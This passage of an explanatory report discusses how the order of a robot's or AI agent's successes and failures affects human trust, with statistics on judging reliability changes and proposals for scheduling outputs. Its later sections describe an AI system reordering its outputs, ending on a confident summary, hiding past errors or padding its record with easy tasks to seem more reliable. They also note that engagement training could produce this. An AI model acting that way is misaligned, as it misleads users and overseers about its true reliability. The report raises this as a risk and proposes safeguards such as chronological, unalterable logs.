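Before concluding that an agent's reliability has changed, a judge should ask how easily the pattern could have happened by chance. If we shuffle 12 successes and 8 failures, about 2% of the possible orders put nine or more successes in the same half. Such an uneven split is fairly strong evidence of a change if the judge is looking at one agent and decided beforehand to compare the two halves. But a manager who checks fifty agents with this same total, none of whose reliability has changed, should expect to find about one split this uneven. Someone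 who tries several dividing points will also find large differences more often.

The judge should also ask whether the last ten tasks were as hard as the first ten, whether any results are missing, and whether anything happened around the tenth task that could explain a change, such as a software update or an injury. Without such an event, a judge might start with a 5% probability of a change at that point. After seeing the record, the judge should raise this to about 49% and estimate the chance of success on the next task at 0.46 for the worsening record and 0.71 for the improving one. If the software did change after the tenth task, the initial probability should be higher, and the estimates should be closer to those in the last row of the table.

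Shorter periods produce more false alarms. Suppose an agent's reliability is always 60% and a display divides its twenty tasks into four groups of five. The chance that at least one group will contain either five successes or at most one is about 50%.

A display with both the total and the rates for fixed periods would show how accurate the agent has been and whether its accuracy may have changed. It could also strengthen the recency effect by drawing attention to the latest period. Researchers could test this by showing people records with the same outcomes in opposite orders, with no summary, the total alone, or the total and the period rates. They should ask how often the agent succeeded and how likely it is to succeed next time, because only the first answer should be the same for both records.

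### Ordering outputs on purpose

If order affects trust, designers can also exploit that effect. Luebbers and colleagues propose that a robot's planning software should penalize actions that are likely to fail more heavily at the beginning or end of an interaction. The robot would then tend to do its riskiest tasks in the middle. After a failure, it could keep working so that the interaction didn't end with the failure. If a user relied on the robot too much, the software could instead put likely failures where the user would notice them most. Luebbers and colleagues did not test such a schedule.

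Freel and colleagues warn that the same techniques could make an AI system seem more reliable than it is. A system could show its accurate outputs last, finish with a confident summary or hide its earlier errors. They add that a system trained to maximise engagement could learn to do this without anyone intending it. Their experiment with the image classifier did not test deliberate sequencing either.

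Deliberately ordering a robot's successes and failures can correct a user's trust only if that trust is already wrong. Suppose a robot succeeds at 60% of its tasks and a user thinks it succeeds at 75%. A few failures at the end might lower the user's estimate to the correct 60%, though only because the failures came last. Another user who already believed the correct figure might end up at 45%. The designer would need to know what each user believes and whether that user shows primacy or recency, because a schedule that raises one user's trust could lower another's. Telling both users that the robot has succeeded at 12 of 20 tasks should be safer, since the designer doesn't need to know any of this. Scheduling real failures to reduce trust is also risky, because a user who relies on the robot too much is less likely to catch them.

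Ordering can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly. If a robot does its hardest tasks first, a user who doesn't know this may conclude that it has improved. Changing the order in which finished outputs appear is worse. Suppose a robot has nine successes in the earlier part of its record and three in the later part, but the system shows the later part first. A careful judge who takes this for the true order will estimate the chance of another success at 0.71 instead of 0.46. Continuing with easy tasks after a failure can also distort the total. Five easy successes would raise it from 12 out of 20 (60%) to 17 out of 25 (68%), without making the robot any more reliable on the original kind of task.

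Freel and colleagues recommend that systems show outputs in chronological order by default, with timestamps, and keep logs that nobody can alter. They also recommend that summaries cover the whole interaction, including past errors. These measures would expose a system that rearranged its outputs or concealed its mistakes, but not a robot that actually did its easiest tasks last. To detect that, users would also need to know how difficult each task was.
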